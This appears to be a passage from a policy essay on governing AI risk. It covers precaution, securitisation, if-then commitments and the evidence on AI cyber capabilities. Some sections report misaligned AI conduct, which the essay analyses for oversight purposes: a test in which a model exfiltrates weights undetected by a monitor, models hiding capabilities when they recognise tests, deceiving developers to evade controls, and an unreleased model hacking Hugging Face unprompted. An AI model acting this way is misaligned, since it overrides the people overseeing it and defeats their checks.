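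The revision brings them closer to Bengio on the facts, but they still disagree with him about what to do. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, as only one part. They think resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence today and "must become central".

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan compare restricting access to powerful models with nuclear non-proliferation, which has needed inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even that worked only because nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. To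 stop dangerous models from spreading, a government would have to license releases, restrict open models and perhaps control the movement of researchers. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on these controls would have little else to protect it.

Resilience means spreading defences across many places. In cybersecurity, this includes rewarding people who report software flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power companies find their own. Against biological attack, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI, so a minister can adopt them before scientists agree on how much AI models help attackers. This makes resilience the best practical proposal from this side of the debate.

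Resilience has limits as a policy, some of which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It depends on legislators, agencies and local bodies working together, and they concede that the US government has a poor record of this. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. A delay of a few months is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems. This is the idea behind Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking abilities.

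The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay they were answering, accepts their view of AI's effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. He argues that AI creates risks even its developers do not foresee, which justifies extraordinary rules. His objection is strongest where nobody knows what to prepare for. Hospitals can practise for ransomware because such attacks have already happened, but nobody has seen an AI system resist being switched off across a national network. Backup power and manual controls would still help, but planners could not be confident that they were enough.

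### Precautions with risks of their own

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected to the strong version of precaution because it "leads in no direction at all". Suppose a rule forbids any step that might cause serious harm until someone proves the step safe. Allowing a medicine, banning it and doing nothing might each cause serious harm, so the rule forbids all three.

Sunstein argued that people find the precautionary principle useful only because they look at some risks and not others. They notice losses more than missed gains. They give more weight to dangers that come easily to mind, and often ignore how unlikely a frightening outcome is. They also tend to assume that nature is safe and new technology is dangerous. Most people can easily picture an AI rebelling, because they have seen it in films, but not a patient dying because a treatment was delayed.

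Self-driving cars are an example of a delayed benefit. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people resist them even though they are safer than human drivers. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year. If we assume for illustration that self-driving cars would eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, a five-year delay would result in about 2,000 additional deaths. That is twice the number needed for the top score in the National Risk Register. But officials would not write a scenario for these deaths, because they would happen in many separate crashes.

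However, most people who worry about loss of control want governments to slow or test the most capable general-purpose models, not to ban self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that hospitals and firms will need decades to absorb the models that already exist. If so, holding back the next model by a year might delay the benefits much less than it seems, which weakens the argument from delayed benefits.

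Sunstein applied the objection to AI in a later paper, *‘We simply do not know’*. He examines maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made most sense when the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is intolerable, and people care little about what they give up. Sunstein thinks AI fails the last condition, because eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

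Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, with unknown odds. The maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, would ban it. That looks foolish if the country can easily afford the loss. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends heavily to eliminate the first few, it may have nothing left for ordinary dangers that are 90% likely.

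Still, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn: "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." An article on the legal site Lawfare goes further, arguing that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin.

The objection therefore defeats the strong version of precaution, but not the weaker claim that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Kaivanto (2025) similarly argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that the weak forms of these two principles are compatible, although rival interest groups promote them. Sunstein adds a duty to count the harm a precaution would do. Most people who want a moratorium have not counted that harm, and neither have most of their critics.

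### The Lords committee's judgement of 2024

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee tried to weigh the error of regulating too strictly against that of regulating too late. It recalled the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag. It also noted that the seatbelt was invented in 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear one until 1983.

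A committee chaired by Baroness Stowell heard 41 expert witnesses and concluded that the government had shifted too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said that they must not distract policymakers. Stowell warned against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks", in a statement that the law firm Burges Salmon reproduced.

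The committee was more worried than these phrases suggest. It defined a catastrophe as an event causing more than 1,000 deaths in Britain, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion in damage, thresholds that roughly match the top scores in the risk register. It thought such an event was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told members that there were no agreed warning indicators, and the committee asked for them "as an immediate priority". Few of those who cite the committee against alarmism mention that it also wanted the law to require safety tests for the riskiest models. It thought relying on companies' promises would be naive.

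The committee's language about existential risk is also odd. It thought it "almost certain" that no existential catastrophe would happen within three years, and "highly likely" that none would happen within a decade. On the probability yardstick, "highly likely" means 80–90%, which leaves a 10–20% chance of a global threat to human life by 2034. The committee probably did not mean this, because it also called the likelihood a "remote chance", which means 5% at most. But read literally, its ten-year estimate falls within the 5–20% range that Lord Strasburger later used to argue for a moratorium.

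By December 2026, nearly three years later, AI had caused no catastrophe on the scale the committee defined, so its short-term forecast looks sound. Its technical assumptions now look weaker. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told members that language models could not make and carry out long-term plans, and that he could not say with any certainty that fixing this would take more than 20 years. AI agents now complete long software projects with little supervision. The heads of MI5 and MI6 have since publicly warned about risks the committee wanted ministers to keep in proportion.

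The government has moved slowly. The Lords did not debate the committee's findings until 21 November 2024 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024), and by then the ministers the committee had addressed were out of office. The science department now keeps a register of AI risks, which the committee had wanted the government to publish. In January 2026, Lord Tarassenko was still asking ministers to consult on compulsory testing.

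### Treating AI as a security threat

Some critics object less to precaution than to putting security services in charge of it. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory behind this objection. It describes securitisation, in which a leader presents something as a threat to survival, says it is urgent, and asks for measures outside ordinary politics. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts it. According to the theory, calling something a security matter gives officials powers and excuses they would not otherwise have, whether or not the threat is real.

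In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) found two kinds of language in 25 American statements about AI. Threat-based language names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action, while risk-based language describes dangers that regulators can manage over time. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentioned China 696 times. About 11% of the passages they coded in that report concerned militarisation and 3% concerned regulation, compared with about 2% and 20% in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

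These counts cannot show that the language caused any policy, and 25 documents is a small sample, but the contrast helps in judging the British documents. The risk register is a tool of ordinary administration. In his 2025 speech McCallum asked for early thinking and did not ask for emergency powers, so he hardly securitised AI by the 1998 definition. His 2026 description of AI as an actor smarter than people comes closer to securitising it, and the new centre inside MI5 moves part of the work into an organisation that keeps secrets.

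American officials have made mistakes with this approach before. In the 1990s, they treated encryption software as a security threat because it could help criminals hide their messages. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how the government restricted exports, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

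However, security measures can also help people outside the country that adopts them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who generally prefer risk management, point out that states dismantled their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated a treaty against such weapons. If a country protects itself by making DNA suppliers screen their orders, a terrorist elsewhere may also find it harder to buy a pathogen.

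Agencies and companies both have reasons to stress danger. A new threat can bring an agency staff, money and a wider remit. A company that warns about its own product also advertises its power, and may end up with rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk of such regulatory capture "real and growing". The word "frontier" has also come to imply danger, according to Palladium's *Frontier Panic*, after starting as a technical label for the most capable models. The British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023.

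A warning can be true even if the people giving it have an incentive to exaggerate, and others have an incentive to play down the risks. Companies that give away open models benefit if regulators think those models are harmless, and ministers want AI firms to invest in their countries. McCallum's explicit disclaimer of hype in 2025 counts in MI5's favour, but a disclaimer is easy to make, and outsiders cannot tell whether he avoided hype unless they see some of the evidence.

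Secrecy makes errors in a threat assessment harder to find. Scientists find errors by reading each other's methods and repeating each other's experiments, and they can do neither with a classified assessment. Agencies have good reasons to hide some things, such as the identity of an informant or the step at which a terrorist's biological work failed. But those reasons seldom apply to an assessment's probability estimate, its confidence rating or the number of experts who disagreed, all of which MI5 could publish without helping an attacker.

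### Whether future dangers crowd out present harms

Many critics, including the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, have said that talk of existential risk distracts from harms that AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Distraction Argument and treats it as one of three common objections that scholars had rarely examined carefully.

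Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more throughout. This suggests that ordinary readers, at least, can worry about both.

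Governments have limited staff, though, and have to choose what they work on. In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. This focus on security still covered some present harms, but it put those involving a criminal or an enemy ahead of those a government department causes by accident, such as through a biased benefits system. A person wrongly refused benefits has good reason to object to that choice, however likely or unlikely loss of control of AI may be.

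### Iraq and the missing caveats

The British and American case for invading Iraq is the most damaging precedent for official warnings. In March 2002, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes as "sporadic and patchy". In September, the government published a dossier based on the committee's work. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either.

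Caveats about the intelligence on Iraq's weapons disappeared in stages, though Lord Butler's official review, published in 2004, found no deliberate distortion. The dossier went to the outer limits of what the intelligence supported and did not make clear how thin that intelligence was. It stated that Iraq could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes, but did not explain that this probably meant short-range battlefield munitions. Many readers assumed it meant missiles.

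Washington also dropped caveats when it published its intelligence on Iraq. In the classified American estimate of October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau said it saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The public version, released a few days later, omitted this dissent and turned many judgements into statements of fact by removing phrases such as "we judge". A Senate committee later criticised both changes.

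Assessing AI risks differs in important ways from assessing Iraq's weapons. In 2002, American and British leaders were seeking support for a war, whereas British ministers have seemed less eager to act on AI than the security chiefs who warn about it. Independent scientists can also study many AI models, although not always the most advanced ones, while very few outsiders could inspect an Iraqi weapons site. Both countries tightened their analytical standards after the war, partly so that assessments would state probability, confidence and dissent clearly.

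But those standards govern written assessments, not speeches or headlines. An analyst might write that loss of control is a remote chance, with low confidence and two departments dissenting. Without lying, a minister could shorten this to "we cannot rule it out", and a newspaper could shorten it again to "spies fear rogue AI". The single agreed view that McCallum wants from the new centre could hide dissent in the same way.

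Saying nothing can also be a serious mistake. Sunstein opposes the strong precautionary principle, but he cites a collection of cases in which governments responded too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos and DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women. Iraq is another example, because Western analysts badly underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Butler found that later analysts had overreacted to such errors. He wrote that this created a risk that worst-case estimates "shorn of their caveats" would become the accepted view.

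## The case for gathering evidence under commitments to act on it

Governments can decide in advance what evidence would justify action, then fund the research that could supply it. This is one way to avoid swinging between missing threats and exaggerating them, as analysts of Iraq did. Similarly, flood agencies can set the river level at which people must evacuate before a storm arrives, so nobody has to argue about it during the storm.

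Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the same idea for AI in 2023 and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must either have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability next year can accept it because they expect it to bring safeguards soon, and those who think the capability will never arrive can accept it because they expect it to require little more than testing.

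People writing such a commitment have to choose an indicator of danger and set a threshold low enough to leave a margin for error. They also have to specify what must be done if the threshold is reached and who must do it, and give outsiders a way to check.

### From indicator to action: biological uplift

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines an attacker with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "tripwire" is the model's ability to give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

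Nobody can directly measure how much a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, because volunteers would have to make and release real weapons. Researchers can instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and let only some of the volunteers use the model. These trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on quick tests of whether a model can answer questions about biology. A model that fails these tests is probably far from the level of uplift that would trigger a commitment to act. Passing shows much less, because correct answers do not prove that the model would help someone do the laboratory work.

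In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest treating a model's risk as intolerable if the model raises an attacker's chance of success at any stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points. They chose this threshold to leave a margin below what they would consider severe.

Suppose 60 volunteers attempt one stage with the model and 60 without it. Fifteen succeed with the model and six without it, so the success rates are 25% and 10%, and the uplift is 15 percentage points. With so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. A developer who compared the 15-point estimate with the threshold would clear the model, but one who compared the upper end of the interval would not. When the interval includes the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial. With 240 people in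 each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 8 to 22 points, and the model would pass under either rule.

The 25-point threshold has weaknesses. A model that raised a novice's chance of completing a whole attack from 1% to 20% would cross Karnofsky's line but might not reach this threshold. The threshold can also miss small gains that compound across stages. If an attack has four independent stages and the model raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 70%, no single stage reaches the threshold, but the chance of completing all four rises from about 6% to 24%. A regulator would do better to add a lower threshold for the whole attack.

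The comparison group matters too. If researchers compare each new model with the one before it, three models in a row could each add 10 points without any of them crossing the threshold. Raman and colleagues warn against this, and a fixed baseline prevents it. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, used the information available on the web in about 2023 as its baseline.

If a model reaches the tripwire, Karnofsky's commitment requires two safeguards. First, the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. Testers, perhaps from outside the company, check this by trying to get the advice themselves. Second, the developer must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

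This approach suits a biological attack because such an attack is a discrete event that developers can try to prevent. Karnofsky concedes that it is much less suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, as passive loss of control probably would.

### Who produces the evidence

Governments can help produce this evidence instead of waiting for it. Besides requiring disclosure and incident reports, as Casper and colleagues proposed, they can protect independent researchers at very little cost. Researchers have to try to break a model's safeguards to find out whether they work, but many companies' terms of service forbid this. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour" for such work.

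Britain has gone further and hired its own testers. The AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as part of the science department, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Companies give it access to leading models before release. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes more than 80 automated cybersecurity tests, but says that such tests often fail to show a model's full capabilities. Teams of cyber and AI experts therefore also probe models by hand.

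To assess the risk of loss of control, the staff break a dangerous ability into smaller ones and test each. Their test of whether a model could copy itself across the internet has 50 tasks. In one, the model must send out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI model noticing. A score on such a test could serve as the indicator in a commitment, and it would not come from the developer's own employees.

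The institute shares its findings with ministers, allied governments and developers, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. It depends on companies' cooperation for early access. It also says it cannot publish all its methods, and the agenda leaves out the details of its work on biology. Ministers can therefore use some findings that other scientists cannot check.

American states have started to turn companies' voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadline for these reports as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. It also says that New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual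 revenue, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers more than injuries. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials might therefore learn of some failures of control before anyone is hurt, which partly addresses the worry that the first conclusive evidence would be a disaster.

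Neither law sets a capability threshold at which a developer must stop. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer writes that framework and can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observed that no regulation had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. Illinois does more to check on developers. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

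### Measures that do tolerably well in several futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, the RAND researchers who defined deep uncertainty, also developed robust decision-making, a method for choosing policies under it. Planners usually agree on a forecast and then look for the policy that best suits it. In robust decision-making, they test each policy against many possible futures, find out where it fails, and improve it. They want a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none.

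A small version has three futures, in which AI progress is slow, steady or very fast. Suppose that without new measures, the harm from AI would be 10, 30 and 100 respectively. Incident reporting costs 1 and prevents 50%, 30% and none of the harm, because very fast progress leaves no time to learn from incidents. Outside testing costs 3 and prevents 60%, 60% and 20%. A worldwide ban on developing more capable models costs 40 and prevents all the harm.

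The fourth policy is outside testing with a pause agreed in advance. We assume that the pause is needed only if progress is very fast, that the tests then give warning early enough half the time, and that the pause costs and achieves as much as the ban. All these figures are invented to show the method. In the table, each loss is the cost of the policy plus the remaining harm. Regret is a policy's loss minus the lowest loss possible in the same future.

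| Policy | Loss if slow | Loss if steady | Loss if very fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 6 | 22 | 101 | 61 |
| Outside testing | 7 | 15 | 83 | 43 |
| Worldwide development ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| Outside testing with an agreed pause | 7 | 15 | 63 | 23 |

Testing with an agreed pause has the smallest maximum regret, and does better than the ban on this measure as long as the tests give timely warning at least 23% of the time. A ban in a single country looks much worse. If it imposed the same burden but prevented only half the harm, its losses would be 45, 55 and 90, higher than those of outside testing alone in every future.

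But this result depends heavily on the assumed harms. If very fast progress caused a harm of 130 instead of 100, the worldwide ban would have the smallest maximum regret. Someone who expects a catastrophe many times worse than a ban has no reason to change their mind because of this table. Under this method, the very fast future also determines the outcome however unlikely it is, so planners still have to agree on which futures to include. They may find it easier to agree on incident reporting, which costs so little that it makes sense alongside any of the other policies.

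### Tests that miss the danger

The case for an agreed pause depends on the tests giving warning. A model's abilities might jump between tests, and users might later get more out of it with better tools. Anthropic's first policy tried to allow for this with a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for how much more capable a model might become as developers scaled it up. After a year, the company found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict it confidently (Anthropic, 2026). The company also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may have improved each test, but it also meant that a sudden jump could go unnoticed for longer.

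A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do. Raman and colleagues suggest measuring how often a model can tell tests from real use. A model that cannot tell them apart should be right about half the time. If it is right 60% of the time, they would treat the risk of deception as intolerable and stop scaling the model up, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They admit that a deceptive model could score 50% by answering at random. A low score is therefore reassuring only if there is already some reason to trust the model.

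No threshold solves this problem completely. Developers can look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, although in 2025 Raman and colleagues thought such methods were not yet mature enough to rely on. Incident reports also help because they come from real use. For active loss of control, though, officials should treat a passed test as weaker evidence than a failed one.

### What two companies did at their thresholds

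In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and found that more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. But according to Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, the commitment to apply stricter safeguards pushed many departments to cooperate on filters that block dangerous requests, and he believes the company would not otherwise have made them as robust.

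Reaching the higher thresholds, however, could have meant a long pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that the threshold had been reached. Two weeks later, it published a new policy that kept only a higher threshold for AI research and dropped the implied promise to pause.

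That one model probably did not cause the new policy, because Karnofsky had been arguing for it for about a year. He thinks a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead, and that ambiguous evidence would not persuade those rivals to stop too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the commitment to pause among many that Anthropic abandoned. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were more sympathetic. They noted that Anthropic had not weakened its existing safeguards and welcomed its new public risk reports, but found that the company would still largely be "grading its own homework".

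OpenAI's threshold led to a much more visible response. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted several experts who thought OpenAI's models had already reached the "critical" level in its own policy. The April 2025 version of that policy, *Preparedness Framework v2*, required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risks of such a model even during development.

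On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached this level. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI stopped all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached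 the threshold.

This is the best evidence so far that a company will slow down at a threshold, and accept a real loss, before anyone has proved the danger. It is less clear that the threshold caused the slowdown. The Hugging Face incident had already alarmed the public, and OpenAI cited both events as reasons. The company also judged its own model, and was rewriting the framework at the same time, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work, which OpenAI disputes.

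A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the framework offered, and a company that learned nothing from such an incident would deserve more criticism. But outsiders need some way to tell whether a revision strengthens the framework or weakens it. It would help to let companies change their thresholds for future models but require them to judge any model already in testing by the old ones.

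### Who decides, and by when

If companies have a reason to judge that their models fall below a threshold, someone else should set it. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51–78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. A forum post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, proposes halting development when models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. An independent body would do the measuring. This threshold is much clearer than most companies' thresholds, but task length is only a rough guide to danger, since two months of bookkeeping would count the same as two months of designing malware.

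Public expectations can also shift. According to *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done this, at least in experiments, and development has continued. One reply is that the 2020 commitment would have used a poor indicator, because a model can deceive someone in a laboratory without being able to cause a catastrophe. That may be true, but a company that simply did not want to stop would make the same argument.

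Calls for more research can also become a way to delay, as they did with tobacco. Governments could make this harder by setting a deadline and a default. For example, they could require safeguards unless someone has shown by a certain date that a model's biological uplift is below the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards when they could not rule out a danger, so in practice their commitments came close to weak precaution, limited to particular models and safeguards.

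This kind of default is fairly easy to accept when the safeguard is a filter, but much harder when it is a long pause that rivals will ignore. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run, and that the approach would need regulation and probably international coordination. Anthropic's retreat supports his view. Only governments can make every competitor stop at the same point, and without agreement from other countries, each can do so only within its own borders.

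Governments could also make commitments about their own planning. The Lords committee asked for warning indicators in 2024. Ministers could choose one, such as a score on the AI Security Institute's self-replication test, and promise that the science department would write a reasonable worst-case scenario for loss of control within three months of a model reaching it. A false alarm would waste a few months of some civil servants' work.

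## How strong the evidence is for each risk

People who want early action and people who call the dangers speculative disagree first about the facts. They often cite the same studies but disagree about how much follows from them. For AI-assisted cyberattack, the evidence includes real attacks and good tests of what models can do. For biological weapons, there are tests but no publicly known attack. For loss of control, tests and a run of minor incidents in 2026 support the early steps of the argument, but the later steps, up to a catastrophe, are inferred.

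### Cyberattack

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. The model must plan an attack, carry out a long chain of steps and recover when one fails. The AISI study *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range, a company network called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to solve. With the same computing budget, the oldest model completed fewer than 2 steps on average and the newest almost 10. Models also got further with more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. Scores therefore depend partly on the tester's budget, and a well-funded attacker might get further than the models did in the test.

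In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability, which some people suspected was exaggerated. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI called the model a "step up" but could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems. Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests, and that no disaster followed its release.

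The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review separated finding flaws from writing code to exploit them, two abilities that the debate had mixed together. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in writing exploits, which is a real jump. The practical gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Anthropic and its partners had reported many more flaws than usual, but they had also launched a search costing more than $100 million, and a search that large would find more flaws even with older tools.

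*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by AISI on 1 December, reports results from a much harder range. The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network whose builders had planted a route for the attacker to find, while Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
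|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figures for the first two ranges come from AISI's earlier testing. The most striking change in the table came within the second half of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, although AISI thought more time or different instructions might have helped. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time. The models solved it the first time AISI used it. They also formed hypotheses about the defences, tested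 them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that successful runs by GPT-6 Astra had a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours. The medians for its successor were $168 and 15.4 hours.

Much of AISI's report covers the limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. The network was small and had no real users, and a setup mistake let the models begin closer to the protected systems than AISI had intended. Automated protection was running, but no security staff were watching for intruders or responding to them. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether a model could avoid detection on a live network, or stay there once somebody noticed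 it. AISI also called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' performance.

A score of 12 out of 12 is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be alarming. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are good evidence that the model can reliably defeat that network. From a hundred more runs against it, we would learn little about how the model would do against a bank.

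Evidence from real software fills part of this gap. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that when experts tested the model for OpenAI, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. Thesis9 reported that AISI's results support OpenAI's classification of the model as Critical for cybersecurity.

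The attacks that British officials see are much less sophisticated. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers had hit organisations in several sectors by combining software originally designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC thought the tools gave the attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

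This is direct evidence of harm, but it doesn't show how much of the harm AI caused, because some of these attackers would have attacked anyway with older tools. The criminals also used different models from the ones AISI tested. They mostly used cheap models to exploit old weaknesses, while the models that solved Zero Energy were doing something close to original research.

Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts could see a surge in the number of flaws companies were finding, but not yet a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. This may be because attackers do not yet have the best models, which companies restrict. Or real attacks may be harder than tests suggest,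 because real networks have people defending them. If the first explanation is right and open models are only a few months behind the frontier, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, attacks should become noticeably more capable during 2027. If they do not, the second explanation will be much more plausible.

AISI also did not measure uplift, which is how much the models it tested would help a human attacker. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a separate uplift trial that AISI had commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. The trial finished before Mythos Preview appeared, so it cannot show what people could do with any of the models in the table.

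In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027. Since then, models have carried out a complete attack on a hardened simulated network, and in July an OpenAI agent broke into a real company without anyone directing it to. Neither case involved a criminal or a hostile state, so the forecast has not failed, but the probability it gave now looks too low. The NCSC has since published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028.

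The main dispute is over whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Bengio and colleagues left the question open, and AISI's ranges cannot settle it while they have no defenders.

### Biological weapons

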